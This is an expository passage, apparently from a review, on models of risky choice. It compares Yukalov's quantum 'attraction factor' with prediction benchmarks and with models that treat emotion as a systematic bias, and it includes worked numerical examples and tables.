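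The theory leaves the second part open. It is the cosine of an unknown angle, which can be anything from −1 to 1. Kovalenko and her colleagues put tanh in its place, an S-shaped function that covers the same range, and the number a sets how sharply it responds. U is an expected utility, in which a payment of x has the utility

1 − exp[−η(100 + x)].

The 100 is the sum participants received at the start, and η measures their dislike of risk. The researchers used cumulative prospect theory with the logit rule for the utility factor f.

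Oddly, the part that stands for rational evaluation now includes loss aversion and distorted probabilities, which economists usually count as departures from rationality. The part that stands for subconscious feeling compares two expected utilities, using the true probabilities and a textbook form of risk aversion. It isn't random either, since q is a fixed number for any given pair of lotteries, and all the noise comes from the logit rule inside f.

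The formula also conflicts with the quarter law, which puts the size of q at one quarter. When U is the same for both lotteries, the formula gives a q of zero.

With the fitted values, a = 1.47 and η = 0.05, the attraction factor q reflects little besides a dislike of large losses. In a choice between a certain loss of 45 units and an even chance of losing 90 or nothing, where each option has a utility factor of one half, U is 0.94 for the certain loss and 0.69 for the gamble, and q lowers the chance of taking the gamble from 50% to 33%. If the losses become gains, q lowers that chance by only 0.2 percentage points. The exponential is nearly flat for gains, and U lies between 0.993 and 1 for every lottery that cannot lose money, so q never exceeds about half a percentage point in choices between gains. Yet Yukalov attributes 32 percentage points to emotion in another choice between gains,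 Kahneman and Tversky's choice between a certain 2,400 pounds and a gamble.

Kovalenko and her colleagues do find a quarter in their model of choice reversals. If they divide people into two equal groups, the best fit gives the groups probabilities p + p(1 − p) and p − p(1 − p) of taking the popular lottery. When p is ½, these are ½ ± ¼, and the researchers suggest that the two quarters could be the attraction factors of people with opposite attitudes to risk. But p(1 − p) is smaller than ¼ for any other p, and their own estimate put the groups' sizes at about three to one rather than equal.

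### How much the formula adds for a group

Kovalenko and her colleagues fitted their models to the choices that 142 people made between 91 pairs of lotteries in one session, then used them to predict the same people's choices between the same pairs in a second session. Ferro's master's thesis, *Horse-race between decision-making models* (2018), which Sornette and Kovalenko helped to supervise, compared more models on the same data. It added rank-dependent utility as an alternative core, in a simple version and in one with a more flexible utility function.

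All the models in the table treat the 142 people as one average person. The last column gives the typical error (the root mean square) in predicting the share of people who chose each lottery in the second session.

| Core theory, with the logit rule | Attraction factor | Parameters | Log-likelihood, first session | Typical error, second session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-dependent utility, simple | No | 4 | −7,541 | 10.5 points |
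| Rank-dependent utility, simple | Yes | 6 | −7,518 | 10.2 points |
| Rank-dependent utility, flexible | No | 5 | −7,512 | 10.2 points |
| Rank-dependent utility, flexible | Yes | 7 | −7,442 | 9.1 points |
| Cumulative prospect theory | No | 5 | −7,432 | 9.1 points |
| Cumulative prospect theory | Yes | 7 | −7,372 | 8.0 points |

The attraction factor improves the fit of every core. Kovalenko and her colleagues used the Wilks test to check whether its two extra parameters could have produced the improvement by luck. The test statistic, which is twice the gain in log-likelihood, is 119 for prospect theory. If the two parameters were useless, it would exceed 6 only about one time in twenty.

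The test treats the 12,922 answers as independent, although each person gave 91 of them. It also assumes that the data can identify both added parameters, but η has no effect when a is zero. The margin is so large that neither weakness seems likely to change the result.

The gain from adding the attraction factor is statistically secure but small. Tossing a coin for every answer would score −8,957. Prospect theory with the logit rule accounts for 96% of the improvement from that score to the best model's, and the attraction factor accounts for the other 4%. Adding the factor raised the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to people's actual choices from 56.3% to 56.5%.

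The choice of core theory matters more than the attraction factor. Prospect theory without an attraction factor fits better than flexible rank-dependent utility with one, and it uses two fewer parameters. With the simple rank-dependent core, the fitted value of a is slightly negative (−0.08), which means people are drawn to the lottery with the lower U. Ferro suggests that this could be a sign of irrational behaviour. It may also mean that q captures whatever the core theory misses, which differs between cores. In that case, a fitted q can't be read as a measurement of emotion.

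Most of the improvement over prospect theory came from pairs with only losses. For the second session, the sum of squared errors fell from 0.76 to 0.59. The 25 pairs with only losses contributed 0.13 of this 0.17 drop, and the 35 pairs with only gains contributed 0.01. The estimate of ordinary loss aversion fell from 1.11 to 1.02, where 1 means no loss aversion, because the attraction factor now accounted for some of the aversion to losses.

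The baseline was also weakest on losses. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, observe that much of the literature estimates only some of the theory's parameters or borrows their values from earlier studies. Kovalenko and Ferro's version uses the same exponent and weighting function for gains and losses. Loss aversion cannot help when both lotteries contain only losses, since it multiplies both values by the same number, so the baseline treats losses as a mirror image of gains. A version with separate parameters for losses might capture much of what the attraction factor captured, but neither comparison included one.

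Kovalenko and her colleagues also fitted the models separately to the "majoritarians" and the "contrarians" of their reversal model. The contrarians' choices responded much less to the value of the lotteries, and an attraction factor made little difference to the fit for this group. Splitting the participants made the predictions for the second session worse. The sum of squared errors was 0.78 for the majoritarians and 0.97 for the contrarians, compared with 0.59 for everyone together. The researchers suspect overfitting, meaning that the models had fitted chance patterns in the first session. But the shares would be harder to predict anyway, because there were only 39 contrarians and shares vary more by chance in a small group.

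### How much it adds for one person

Fitting a model to one person is harder because, with only 91 answers, changing one can shift the estimates a good deal. Kovalenko and her colleagues therefore assumed that everyone's parameters come from a common distribution. They estimated this distribution from the whole group and used it to pull unusual individual estimates towards the middle. They also gave everyone the group's values of a and η, so that the models with and without an attraction factor had the same number of individual parameters.

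On average, prospect theory correctly predicted 73% of a person's choices in the second session without the attraction factor and 74% with it, a difference of about one question out of 91. Adding the factor increased the number of correct predictions for about half of the people and left it unchanged for another fifth.

Adding the attraction factor improved the log-likelihood for two-thirds of the people. The average rose from −99.31 to −98.34, but both figures are puzzling because choosing at random on all 91 questions would score better, at −63. The figures probably include the penalty for unusual parameters as well as the fit to the choices, which makes the gain difficult to interpret.

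Forecasts that use no theory of choice do nearly as well. People reversed about 29% of their choices, so predicting that everyone would repeat their first answer would have been right about 71% of the time. Predicting that everyone would take the more popular lottery in each pair would have been right about 72% of the time, judging by how often the two groups chose it. Both forecasts work only because the second session repeated the questions from the first. Because it had no new questions, the second session also could not show how well the fitted models predict answers to them.

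The best model can also differ between a group and its individual members, since an average over many people need not resemble any of them. Ferro, Kovalenko and Sornette (2021), in *Estimation and Comparison Between Rank-Dependent Expected Utility, Cumulative Prospect Theory*, found that prospect theory with an attraction factor describes the group best, but rank-dependent utility, with or without that factor, describes more of the individuals.

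The evidence about individuals is weak. In his thesis, Ferro used two statistical tests to decide between the rank-dependent and prospect theory families for each person, and both tests allow for a draw. The stricter test gave a draw for 70–80% of people and the more lenient one for 40–45%. No one whom the lenient test clearly assigned to one family in the first session was clearly assigned to the other in the second. This suggests that some people consistently think about their final wealth and others about gains and losses.

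Ferro also reports that models with an attraction factor describe most people best. But within each family of models, he compared the versions with and without the factor and picked the better one for each person, however small the margin. In the second session, the rank-dependent model did better with the attraction factor for 55% of the 142 people, which is not clearly different from an even split.

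### The limit of prediction

Several models predicted 73% or 74% of the choices in the second session. Kovalenko and her colleagues attribute this to a limit on prediction set by the randomness of choice. If a person takes one lottery with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25, even someone who knows these probabilities can predict the choice correctly at most 75% of the time on average.

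They calculated from their fitted model that its hit rates should average 75%, with a standard deviation of nine percentage points between people, if its probabilities were right and stayed the same for two weeks. The actual average was 74%, with the same standard deviation. By the same calculation, for 80 of the 142 people, the model had less than a 5% chance of predicting more than 85% of their choices.

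This calculation assumes the model's own probabilities are correct, so it cannot establish a limit on other models' accuracy. Suppose a forecaster knows only that it rains on 30% of days. If he always predicts a dry day, he expects to be right 70% of the time, and he is, but someone with a barometer can still do better. Similarly, the agreement between 75% and 74% means that the model's probabilities are well calibrated, but a model with more information could predict more accurately.

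The reversals provide a limit that doesn't depend on any model. Let p be the probability that a person takes the likelier option in a given question. The best possible hit rate for that question is p, and the chance of a reversal is 2p(1 − p). Across all the questions, reversals averaged 29%, which leaves two extreme cases:

- If p is the same in every question, then 2p(1 − p) = 0.29 gives p = 0.82, and the best possible hit rate is 82%.
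- If people are certain about some questions and toss a coin on the rest, the coin tosses must make up 58% of the questions. The best possible hit rate is then 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5 = 0.71, or 71%.

The true limit is between 71% and 82% if people's probabilities didn't change between the sessions and they didn't remember their first answers. The 74% could therefore be close to the limit or eight points below it.

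The limit also depends on the experiment. Hey and Orme's reversal rate of 25% puts it between 75% and 85%. In Spicer and colleagues' experiment, people gave the same answer 80.7% of the time, which puts the limit between about 81% and 89%.

The limit on predicting the share of a group that makes each choice is different, because individual wavering averages out. With 142 people, chance alone shifts a share by about four percentage points, but the best model in the table above was typically off by eight, so some of its error must come from systematic tendencies that it missed.

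### Wording, deadlines and targets

Zhang and Kjellström (2021), in *A Subjective Model of Human Decision Making Based on Quantum Decision Theory*, let the attraction factor depend on the circumstances of a choice as well as on the payments. They work on robotics and machine learning at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, and they used data from two experiments by Adele Diederich and colleagues. In each round, participants chose between a certain part of an initial sum and a gamble with the same average payment. The experimenters varied three things:

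- **Wording.** With 100 points at stake, they offered the certain option either as "Keep 40" or as "Lose 60", which come to the same thing.
- **Time.** Participants had either one second or three seconds to decide.
- **Need.** In some blocks of questions, participants kept their points only if they reached a target, such as 2,500 or 3,500.

The first experiment had 19 participants, who answered 960 questions each. The second had 58, and Zhang and Kjellström used data from 55 of them, who answered 624 questions each.

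Zhang and Kjellström's model keeps the min and tanh of the earlier formula but changes the inputs to the tanh. These are now the distance from the target, whether the participant won or lost the last gamble, and the wording of the certain option, which has a stronger effect when time is short. The utility factor is a prospect theory value with the logit rule. They fitted the model to each person separately, using five-sixths of the answers to predict the remaining sixth and repeating this until they had predicted every answer.

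| Ingredients of the attraction factor | Hit rate, first experiment | Hit rate, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 67.7% |
| Last gamble | 78.6% | 68.8% |
| Distance from target | 78.3% | 69.1% |
| Wording and time | 80.2% | 71.7% |
| Wording, time and last gamble | 80.2% | 71.9% |
| All | 81.2% | 72.4% |

These gains of five percentage points are much larger than the one-point gain in the earlier comparison. Most of the improvement comes from the wording, which biases choices predictably. People tend to avoid the gamble when they can "keep" something and to take it when they would otherwise "lose" something. The last gamble is the input closest to a passing mood, since people may feel lucky after a win and cautious after a loss. It improves predictions on its own but adds almost nothing once the model includes the wording.

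A rational person would also consider the distance from the target, so it is hardly an emotional influence, although Zhang and Kjellström count it as a subconscious factor. Participants who will forfeit their points unless they reach 3,500 have a good reason to gamble when they are far behind and to play safe when they are nearly there.

The model without an attraction factor had no information about wording, time limits or targets, so its lower score shows only that these things matter. Testing the formula p = f + q would require a rival model that uses the same inputs in a different place, for example by adding them to the utilities inside the logit rule, and Zhang and Kjellström's comparison doesn't include one. Their fitted attraction factors in the first experiment also form a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, whereas the quarter law would suggest values around plus and minus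 one quarter.

Zhang and Kjellström gave the same information to three machine-learning methods. The best was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, but the full model beat it in both experiments, with 81.2% against 80.0% in the first. A small neural network with ten units in its hidden layer did worst. They point out that the network had too little data. With a few hundred answers per person, a formula that already contains the right terms has an advantage over a method that has to learn them from the data.

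### Prediction contests and large data sets

Larger studies have tested whether that advantage lasts with more data. They mostly predict the share of people who choose each option, and these predictions can get closer to a perfect score than predictions about individuals.

Erev, Ert, Plonsky and colleagues (2017), in *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, held an open contest in which researchers had to predict people's choices in new problems. The organisers provided a model of their own called BEAST, short for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools. In BEAST, a person takes A over B if

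[E(A) − E(B)] + [S(A) − S(B)] + e > 0.

E is the person's best estimate of the average payment, e is a random error, and S is the average of a few payments that the person imagines receiving. The person samples some of these payments according to the true probabilities. For others, the person treats all outcomes as equally likely, concentrates on the worst outcome, or considers only whether the payment is a gain or a loss.

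Because the samples are few, S varies from one occasion to the next, and because some of them are biased, it also errs in predictable directions. Noise and bias therefore come from the same process, as in Khaw and colleagues' theory of imprecise numbers. BEAST reproduces 14 classic anomalies, including the Allais paradox, without decision weights, and the leading entries in the contest were variants of it.

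For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices in about ten thousand problems, far more than any earlier experiment on risky choice. They trained neural networks on the data but restricted some of them to the form of a known theory, such as expected utility or prospect theory, and let the network find the best curves within that form. Less restricted networks predicted better, which means that the classical theories leave out something systematic. The most accurate interpretable theory mixes two utility functions and two weighting functions in proportions that depend on the problem. The improvement came from describing bias, specifically how people's leanings vary with the problem.

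Plonsky and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, combined psychological theory with machine learning. Their model, BEAST-GB, feeds the predictions and components of BEAST into gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It won a second contest in 2018. On the large data set of Peterson and colleagues, it also predicted better than neural networks trained on the data alone. Psychological theory thus remained useful even with thousands of problems to learn from, and machine learning corrected the theory's errors.

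Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, went beyond lotteries by further training a large language model on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. In almost every experiment, the resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than specialised psychological models did. Centaur gives a probability to each possible response, so it allows for variability without a separate formula for noise.

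Neither BEAST-GB nor Centaur has a separate term for emotion. They may still have learned some of its effects, because a feeling that regularly pushes people towards one option affects the choice data in the same way as any other bias.

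## Emotion as a systematic force on choice

Yukalov models emotion as a disturbance added to a rational choice probability. Most psychologists and economists who model emotion treat it as a systematic influence instead. In their models, people evaluate the options by both feeling and calculation, and both evaluations affect the choice. Knowing how people felt about the options would then make it possible to predict which way their choices would shift.

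### Feelings that barely register the odds

Loewenstein, Weber, Hsee and Welch named one version of this idea "risk as feelings" in 2001. People judge a risk by its odds and stakes, but they also react to it emotionally, and that reaction depends on things a calculation leaves out, such as how vividly they can picture the outcome. When feeling and judgement disagree, people often act on the feeling. Rick and Loewenstein give the example of insurance against dying on a flight. People offered to pay slightly more for a policy limited to terrorism than for one that covered any cause of death, including terrorism.

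The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues call a related habit the affect heuristic, in which people consult their good or bad feeling about something instead of analysing it. In one of their demonstrations, one group rated a gamble that paid $9 with a probability of 7 in 36. A second group rated the same gamble with a five-cent loss if they didn't win, and found it much more attractive. Few people have a clear feeling for how good $9 is until they see it beside a tiny loss. Random error could lead some people to prefer the worse gamble, but it would not make that gamble more attractive on average.

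Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, found that feelings also change how people respond to probability. When both prizes were certain, 70% of participants chose $50 over meeting and kissing their favourite film star. When each prize had a 1% chance, 65% chose the kiss. In another experiment, participants imagined a risk of either losing $20 or receiving a painful but harmless electric shock, and named the most they would pay to avoid it. The table gives the median answers.

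| Outcome to avoid | At a 1% chance | At a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The amount people would pay to avoid a monetary loss closely follows its probability, while the amount they would pay to avoid an electric shock hardly changes with the odds. Rottenstreich and Hsee suggest that a possible shock arouses fear almost regardless of how likely it is. Prospect theory in its usual form can't explain this, because it gives a 1% chance the same decision weight whatever the outcome.

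Even moods unrelated to a decision can push many people in the same direction. Rick and Loewenstein describe a study of 26 countries from 1982 to 1997 that found stock markets rose more on days that were sunny for the time of year. A mood that would look like noise in one investor can therefore shift a whole market if many investors share it.

### Averaging a feeling and a calculation

Mukherjee's dual system model of 2010 turns this insensitivity to odds into a formula. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2012), in *Dual processing model of medical decision-making*, write the value of a lottery with n possible outcomes as

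V = γ × (1/n) Σ x^m + (1 − γ) × k Σ p x.

The first sum is the affective part, in which every possible outcome counts equally, however likely it is. The second sum is the rational part, in which each payment x counts in proportion to its probability p. The exponent m, between 0 and 1, makes feelings rise less with each further increase in payment, and k converts the two parts to a common scale. The weight γ runs from 0 for pure calculation to 1 for pure feeling. Mukherjee expects it to be higher for emotionally rich outcomes, under time pressure and when people decide for themselves.

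Take a 1% chance of 100 pounds, with nothing otherwise. Let m be ½ and k be 0.1, so that 100 pounds for certain is worth 10 on both scales, and let γ be ½. The affective part is (10 + 0)/2 = 5 and the rational part is 0.1 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.1, so

V = 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 2.55.

A certain sum of y pounds is worth 0.5√y + 0.05y, which equals the ticket's value of 2.55 when y is about 14. This person would therefore pay up to about 14 pounds for a ticket that returns one pound on average. Raising the chance of winning to 99% changes only the rational part, from 0.1 to 9.9, which makes the ticket worth 67 pounds. The table gives the certain sum, in pounds, that this person values as much as each lottery.

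| Weight of feeling (γ) | 1% chance of 100 | 50% chance of 100 | 99% chance of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 48 | 94 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 38 | 67 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

A low γ gives answers like those about losing $20, and a high γ gives answers like those about the shock. Lopsided errors can also make people overvalue long shots and undervalue near certainties, as in Blavatskyy's theory, so this pattern does not rule out noise.

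The effect of how a lottery is described is harder to explain as noise. Suppose an experimenter replaces a 50% chance of 100 pounds with a 25% chance of drawing a red ticket and a 25% chance of drawing a blue one, each worth 100 pounds. The payments and their overall probabilities stay the same, so errors that depend only on these do too. In Mukherjee's model, however, the affective part rises from 5 to (10 + 10 + 0)/3 = 6.67, and the lottery's worth rises from 38 to 48 pounds. Djulbegovic and colleagues list this event-splitting effect among the known phenomena the model explains. Yukalov's quality formula ranks the two descriptions in the opposite order.

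The same feature is also a weakness because, as Schneider (2016) notes in *Dual Process Utility Theory*, it can make Mukherjee's model favour a plainly inferior lottery. If the blue ticket pays 99 pounds instead of 100, the two-ticket lottery is worse than an undivided 50% chance of 100 pounds, yet the model gives it a value of 5.81, compared with 5.00 for the undivided chance. People do make such mistakes when the inferiority is hard to see, but the formula predicts them even when the inferiority is obvious.

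Djulbegovic and colleagues apply the model to doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. If the benefit of treating a sick patient is four times the harm of treating a healthy one, treatment maximizes expected utility whenever the probability of disease exceeds 20%. They model the affective part as regret, which does not depend on that probability. Suppose γ is 0.3 and the harm to a healthy patient counts as 1. If the regret over leaving a sick patient untreated is 2 and the regret over treating a healthy one is 1, the threshold falls to about 16%. With the two regrets swapped, it rises to about 24%. Noise would scatter doctors' decisions around 20%, whereas regret moves the threshold, which could explain why doctors overtreat some conditions and undertreat others. Djulbegovic and colleagues did not test this on doctors' actual choices.

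### The effort of resisting a feeling

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Bhatia (2015), in *Modeling the interplay between affect and deliberation*, treat feelings as impulses that people can override at a cost. The person chooses the option x that maximises

U(x) − h × [M(x*) − M(x)].

U(x) is the option's expected utility, which is the rational part. M(x) is the emotional pull towards it, and x* is the option with the strongest pull. The bracket measures how far the person's choice falls short of what they feel like doing, and h is the amount subtracted for each unit of restraint. h rises when willpower is low or when another task occupies the mind. Since M(x*) is the same whatever the person picks, the rule amounts to maximising U(x) + h M(x).

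For lotteries, M(x) is a weighted sum of the outcomes' utilities, which are scaled by the intensity of the feeling and increased for losses. The weight is w(p) = c + bp for probabilities between 0 and 1, 0 for an impossible outcome, and 1 for a certain one. It jumps to about c as soon as an outcome becomes possible and then rises slowly with probability.

Suppose c is 0.3, b is 0.4, the intensity is 1 and utility equals money. A 1% chance of 100 pounds has U = 1 and M = 0.304 × 100 = 30.4, while a certain sum y has U = M = y. The ticket is worth (1 + 30.4h)/(1 + h) pounds, which is 10.80 when h is ½ and 20.60 when h is 2. If the alternative is 15 pounds, a rested person (h = ½) takes the money and a distracted person (h = 2) takes the ticket.

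Errors that favor neither option could not push the share choosing the ticket past half. If most rested people took the money but most distracted people chose the ticket, that would point to a systematic bias. Schneider cites evidence that a demanding second task makes people more averse to small risks, and that time pressure makes them more cautious about gains. This evidence agrees with the model for likely gains, since the same calculation lowers the value of a 99% chance of 100 pounds from 89 to 79 pounds, but it does not test the prediction about long shots.

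In this formula, the intensity of the feeling and the difficulty of restraint affect choice only through their product. An experimenter therefore cannot tell from choices between lotteries whether someone has strong feelings or little willpower without deliberately varying one of them.

### A game between belief and action

Bracha and Brown (2010), in *Affective Decision Making*, let emotion act on beliefs about the outcomes. They want to explain optimism, as when someone who has been drinking thinks it safe to drive home. In their main example, a person may suffer a loss and decides how much insurance to buy. Let w_B be the person's wealth if the loss happens, w_G the wealth if it does not, I the amount of cover and r the price of each pound of cover. If the person believes that the loss has probability p, the expected utility is

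E(I, p) = p u(w_B + (1 − r)I) + (1 − p) u(w_G − rI).

The rational process takes p as given and chooses the cover I that maximises E. The emotional process takes I as given and chooses the belief p that maximises E minus a mental cost. This cost grows as p moves away from the true probability p₀, because people have to search harder for memories and excuses that support the belief. Bracha and Brown treat the two processes as players in a game. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither process would change its choice given the other's.

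Suppose someone with 100,000 pounds has a 10% chance of losing 60,000, and an insurer charges 12 pence for each pound of cover. Let utility be the logarithm of wealth, and let the mental cost be 1.5 times the Kullback–Leibler information between the person's belief p and the actual probability p₀. Someone who believes the 10% buys 42,000 pounds of cover. A loss would still leave them poorer, so it is more pleasant to think it less likely, and their belief falls to 8.8%. At 8.8%, they buy only 32,000 pounds of cover. A loss would now leave them poorer still, so their belief falls further. The process settles at a belief of 6.9% and 15,000 pounds of cover.

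If the insurer charged the fair price of 10 pence, the person could insure fully and be equally well off whether or not the loss occurred, so they would have no reason to distort their belief. When the mental cost of distorting beliefs is very high, beliefs stay at the true probability and the model reduces to expected utility theory.

Expected utility with random errors implies that a campaign stressing the size of a loss should raise the average amount of cover. Bracha and Brown show that such a campaign can reduce cover, because a larger loss also gives people more reason to believe that it won't happen. In the example above, logarithmic utility keeps the belief at 6.9% and a larger loss increases cover. Cover can fall if a person's dislike of a given bet does not depend on wealth. Underinsured people then become more optimistic as the loss grows, and they buy less if their beliefs change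 easily enough. Bracha and Brown cite consumer research in which frightening messages about smoking led people to discount the danger. This fits the predicted direction but doesn't test the equations.

### Adding values or adding probabilities

Mukherjee adds emotion to the value of an option, as do Loewenstein and his colleagues, while Yukalov adds it to the choice probability. Schneider offers a justification for adding values, based on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that was originally about combining the preferences of a society's members. If the affective and reflective evaluations and the person's overall preferences all obey expected utility theory, and the person prefers one option to another whenever both evaluations rank it higher, then the theorem implies that the overall value is a weighted average of the two evaluations.

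But the theorem does not cover the choices that prompted these models. A weighted average of two expected utilities is itself an expected utility, so it can't produce the Allais pattern. Schneider produces the pattern by distorting the probabilities in the affective evaluation. He acknowledges recent proofs that no comparable theorem holds for preferences that depart from expected utility.

His version does make a distinctive prediction about delay. The value of receiving x with probability p after a time t is

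V = (1 − θ) δ^t w(p) u(x) + θ p x,

where θ is the weight of reflection and δ, which is below 1, makes the affective part fade with delay. Suppose someone must choose between 9 euros for certain and an 80% chance of 12 euros. Let θ be ½, let u be the square root and let w(0.8) be 0.6. If both options pay now, the certain sum leads by 0.16. If both pay late enough for the affective part to halve, the gamble leads by 0.07, because the average payment of 9.60 euros now counts for more. Experiments have found that people do take more risks when all the payments are delayed. A delay that only made choices noisier would not turn a majority for the certain sum into a majority for the gamble.

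### Feelings in an accumulation model

All of these models give each option a fixed value, so they don't predict how long a choice takes or how often a person will waver. An accumulation model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, predicts both. A feeling can enter this model in four places.

| What the feeling changes | Effect on the choice | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
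| Drift towards one option | The same lean in quick and slow choices | Faster if the feeling agrees with the evidence, slower if it opposes it |
| Starting point nearer one option | A lean that is strongest in quick choices | The favoured option comes faster |
| Lower threshold for both options | Closer to an even split | Faster |
| More noise | Closer to an even split | Faster |

A change in the drift or the starting point biases choices systematically, whereas a lower threshold or more noise makes them less predictable without favouring either option. The two accounts of emotion are therefore different settings of one model, and researchers can fit them to the same choices and response times. Volz and Hertwig (2016) urged researchers to map emotions onto decision models in this way, and Roberts and Hutcherson did so for the drift-diffusion model in a 2019 review. However, noise cannot be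 estimated entirely on its own, because doubling the noise, the drift and the threshold together leaves every prediction the same. Researchers therefore have to fix one of them in advance.

Diederich and Trueblood (2018) split the accumulation of evidence into two stages. Evidence drifts first as prospect theory implies, representing intuition, and then as expected utility theory implies, representing deliberation. The second stage starts where the first stopped, so the early feeling influences deliberation. If the evidence reaches a threshold during the first stage, the choice is made without deliberation. Diederich (2023), in *A Dynamic Dual Process Model for Binary Choices*, shows that the formula of Loewenstein and his colleagues also fits this scheme, with the affective part as the first drift and expected utility as the second.

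Consider again the "keep" or "lose" choice between a certain sum and a gamble with the same average payment. Suppose that a risk-neutral person's drift is 0 in the second stage, so that deliberation favours neither option. The evidence then ends at either threshold with chances that depend only on its position at the switch, which gives

P(certain sum) = ½ + dT/(2b),

where d is the drift in the first stage, T is the average time spent in that stage and b is the threshold. Diederich illustrates the model with a drift of 0.15 towards the certain sum when the wording mentions gains and 0.2 towards the gamble when it mentions losses. With those values, noise of size 1 and a first stage lasting at most 20 units of time, the model gives these results.

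| Threshold | Takes the certain sum, "keep" wording | Takes the certain sum, "lose" wording | Effect of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 40% | 17 points |
| 5 | 72% | 22% | 50 points |
| 10 | 65% | 31% | 34 points |
| 40 | 54% | 45% | 9 points |

People under time pressure lower their thresholds. Lowering the threshold from 40 to 5 makes the wording matter more, because more choices end before deliberation can dilute the first impression. Below 5, choices become so hasty that noise outweighs the feeling as well. Neither a bias nor noise alone would make the effect of wording rise and then fall.

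In *A Dual-process Model of Framing Effects in Risky Choice* (2015), Guo, Trueblood and Diederich expected time pressure to strengthen the effect of wording, and their experiments published in 2017 confirmed this. Diederich and Trueblood used those data to compare several two-system models with two single-process ones. One of the two-system models accounted for the choices and response times significantly better than all the other models.

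That result supports an early bias followed by a correction, but the bias need not be emotional. Someone who reads the word "lose" before working out the amounts would also start with a drift towards the gamble. *Dual Process Models*, World Wide's listing of research seminars, includes a similar proposal, in which a single process attends to some features before others and so looks like two systems. Diederich also warns against assuming that a quick choice is intuitive, since people decide quickly when a choice is easy.

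### The charge that these models are deterministic and fitted

Yukalov and Yukalova raise two objections to models that add emotional terms to expected utility. The models contain parameters that researchers have to fit, which weakens their predictions. The models also assume people always choose the option with the highest value, although real choices vary.

Diederich also calls the formula of Loewenstein and his colleagues static and deterministic, but a logit rule is enough to make such a model probabilistic. In Mukherjee's model with γ at ½, a 1% chance of 100 pounds is worth 2.55 and 10 pounds for certain is worth 2.08. With the noise level μ at 0.5, the logit rule gives a 72% probability of choosing the gamble. With γ at 0.1 and the same μ, the probability is 22%. Feeling changes which option is more likely to be chosen and μ sets how much choices vary, so the model can represent the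 two effects separately. Yukalov and Yukalova's utility factor would also make such a model probabilistic when β is above zero, since they allow its U to be any value functional.

The complaint about fitting is fairer. Mukherjee's model needs values for γ, m and k, Loewenstein and his colleagues leave the exact form of h open, and Bracha and Brown require only a general shape for the mental cost. This freedom lets a researcher fit many patterns after the fact. But Yukalov's rules also rest on chosen numbers, such as the base of 30, and fitting a parameter is not a problem if the model then predicts choices that were not used in the fitting.

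Charpentier, De Neve and colleagues (2016), in *Models of Affective Decision-making*, came close to this standard by measuring feelings directly. They asked people how they felt about winning and losing various amounts, modelled how those feelings depended on the amounts, and used that to predict the same people's gambles. The feelings predicted choices better than models based on the monetary values did. Losses did not produce stronger feelings than equal gains, but people gave their feelings about losses more weight when they chose. A model fitted only to choices would not have shown that loss aversion came from this weighting.

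Schneider proposes a test that doesn't require measuring feelings. His θ describes how much a person relies on reflection in general, so its value should be the same whether it is estimated from that person's choices between lotteries or between earlier and later payments.

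## Do feelings make people's choices less consistent?

Lee, Amir and Ariely (2009), in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, found that consumers who relied more on their feelings made more consistent choices. If emotions acted as noise, these consumers should have contradicted themselves more often, as many academics would expect. The researchers asked 16 doctoral students in economics or psychology to rate behaviours such as impulsiveness and long-term planning as rational or irrational, and another 16 to rate the same behaviours as cognitive or emotional. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.95.

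The prediction concerns only the random variation that Yukalov attributes to emotion, because a steady bias need not make anyone less consistent.

### Gadgets shown by name or by picture

Lee and colleagues showed people eight or ten electronic gadgets, including a pen with a built-in radio and a key chain that records speech. After studying the gadgets for as long as they liked, participants chose between every pair in random order. The researchers then counted violations of transitivity, or cycles in which a participant chose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

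Three gadgets make three pairs, which allow eight possible sets of answers, and two of the eight are cycles. Someone who tosses a coin for every pair will therefore make a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three. Eight gadgets contain 56 such groups and ten contain 120, so a coin-tosser averages 14 cycles with eight gadgets and 30 with ten. Now suppose that a person has a fixed ranking but picks the lower-ranked gadget with probability s in each pair. The chance of a cycle in any group of three is

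(1 − s)²s + s²(1 − s) = s(1 − s),

and this formula turns the observed number of cycles into a rough rate of slips.

| More emotional condition, against less emotional condition | People | Cycles, more emotional | Cycles, less emotional | Implied slips, more against less emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures against names, online | 534 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.3% against 4.0% |
| Pictures against names, laboratory | 75, including a third group | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.7% against 2.6% |
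| Colour against black-and-white pictures | 88 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.9% against 1.9% |
| High against low trust in feelings, gadgets shown by name | 202, including the row below | 3.7 | 6.3 | 3.2% against 5.5% |
| High against low trust in feelings, gadgets shown by picture | see the row above | 2.3 | 2.5 | 1.9% against 2.1% |
| Memorising ten digits against three | 40 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.3% against 3.5% |

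To change people's trust in their feelings, the researchers asked them to describe either two or ten occasions when following a feeling had turned out well. Thinking of ten is hard, so people conclude that such occasions are rare and trust their feelings less. In the memory task, people holding ten digits in memory had less capacity to weigh up features and had to go by liking.

Participants in all the groups were mostly consistent, averaging fewer than two cycles each with eight gadgets. The quarter law predicts that 75% of people will choose the more attractive of two equally useful options. If each person also chose it only 75% of the time, a participant would average about 10.5 cycles. Participants may have remembered some earlier choices, since the task took only a couple of minutes. Even so, if the law applies to choices like these, its 75% must mostly describe differences between people.

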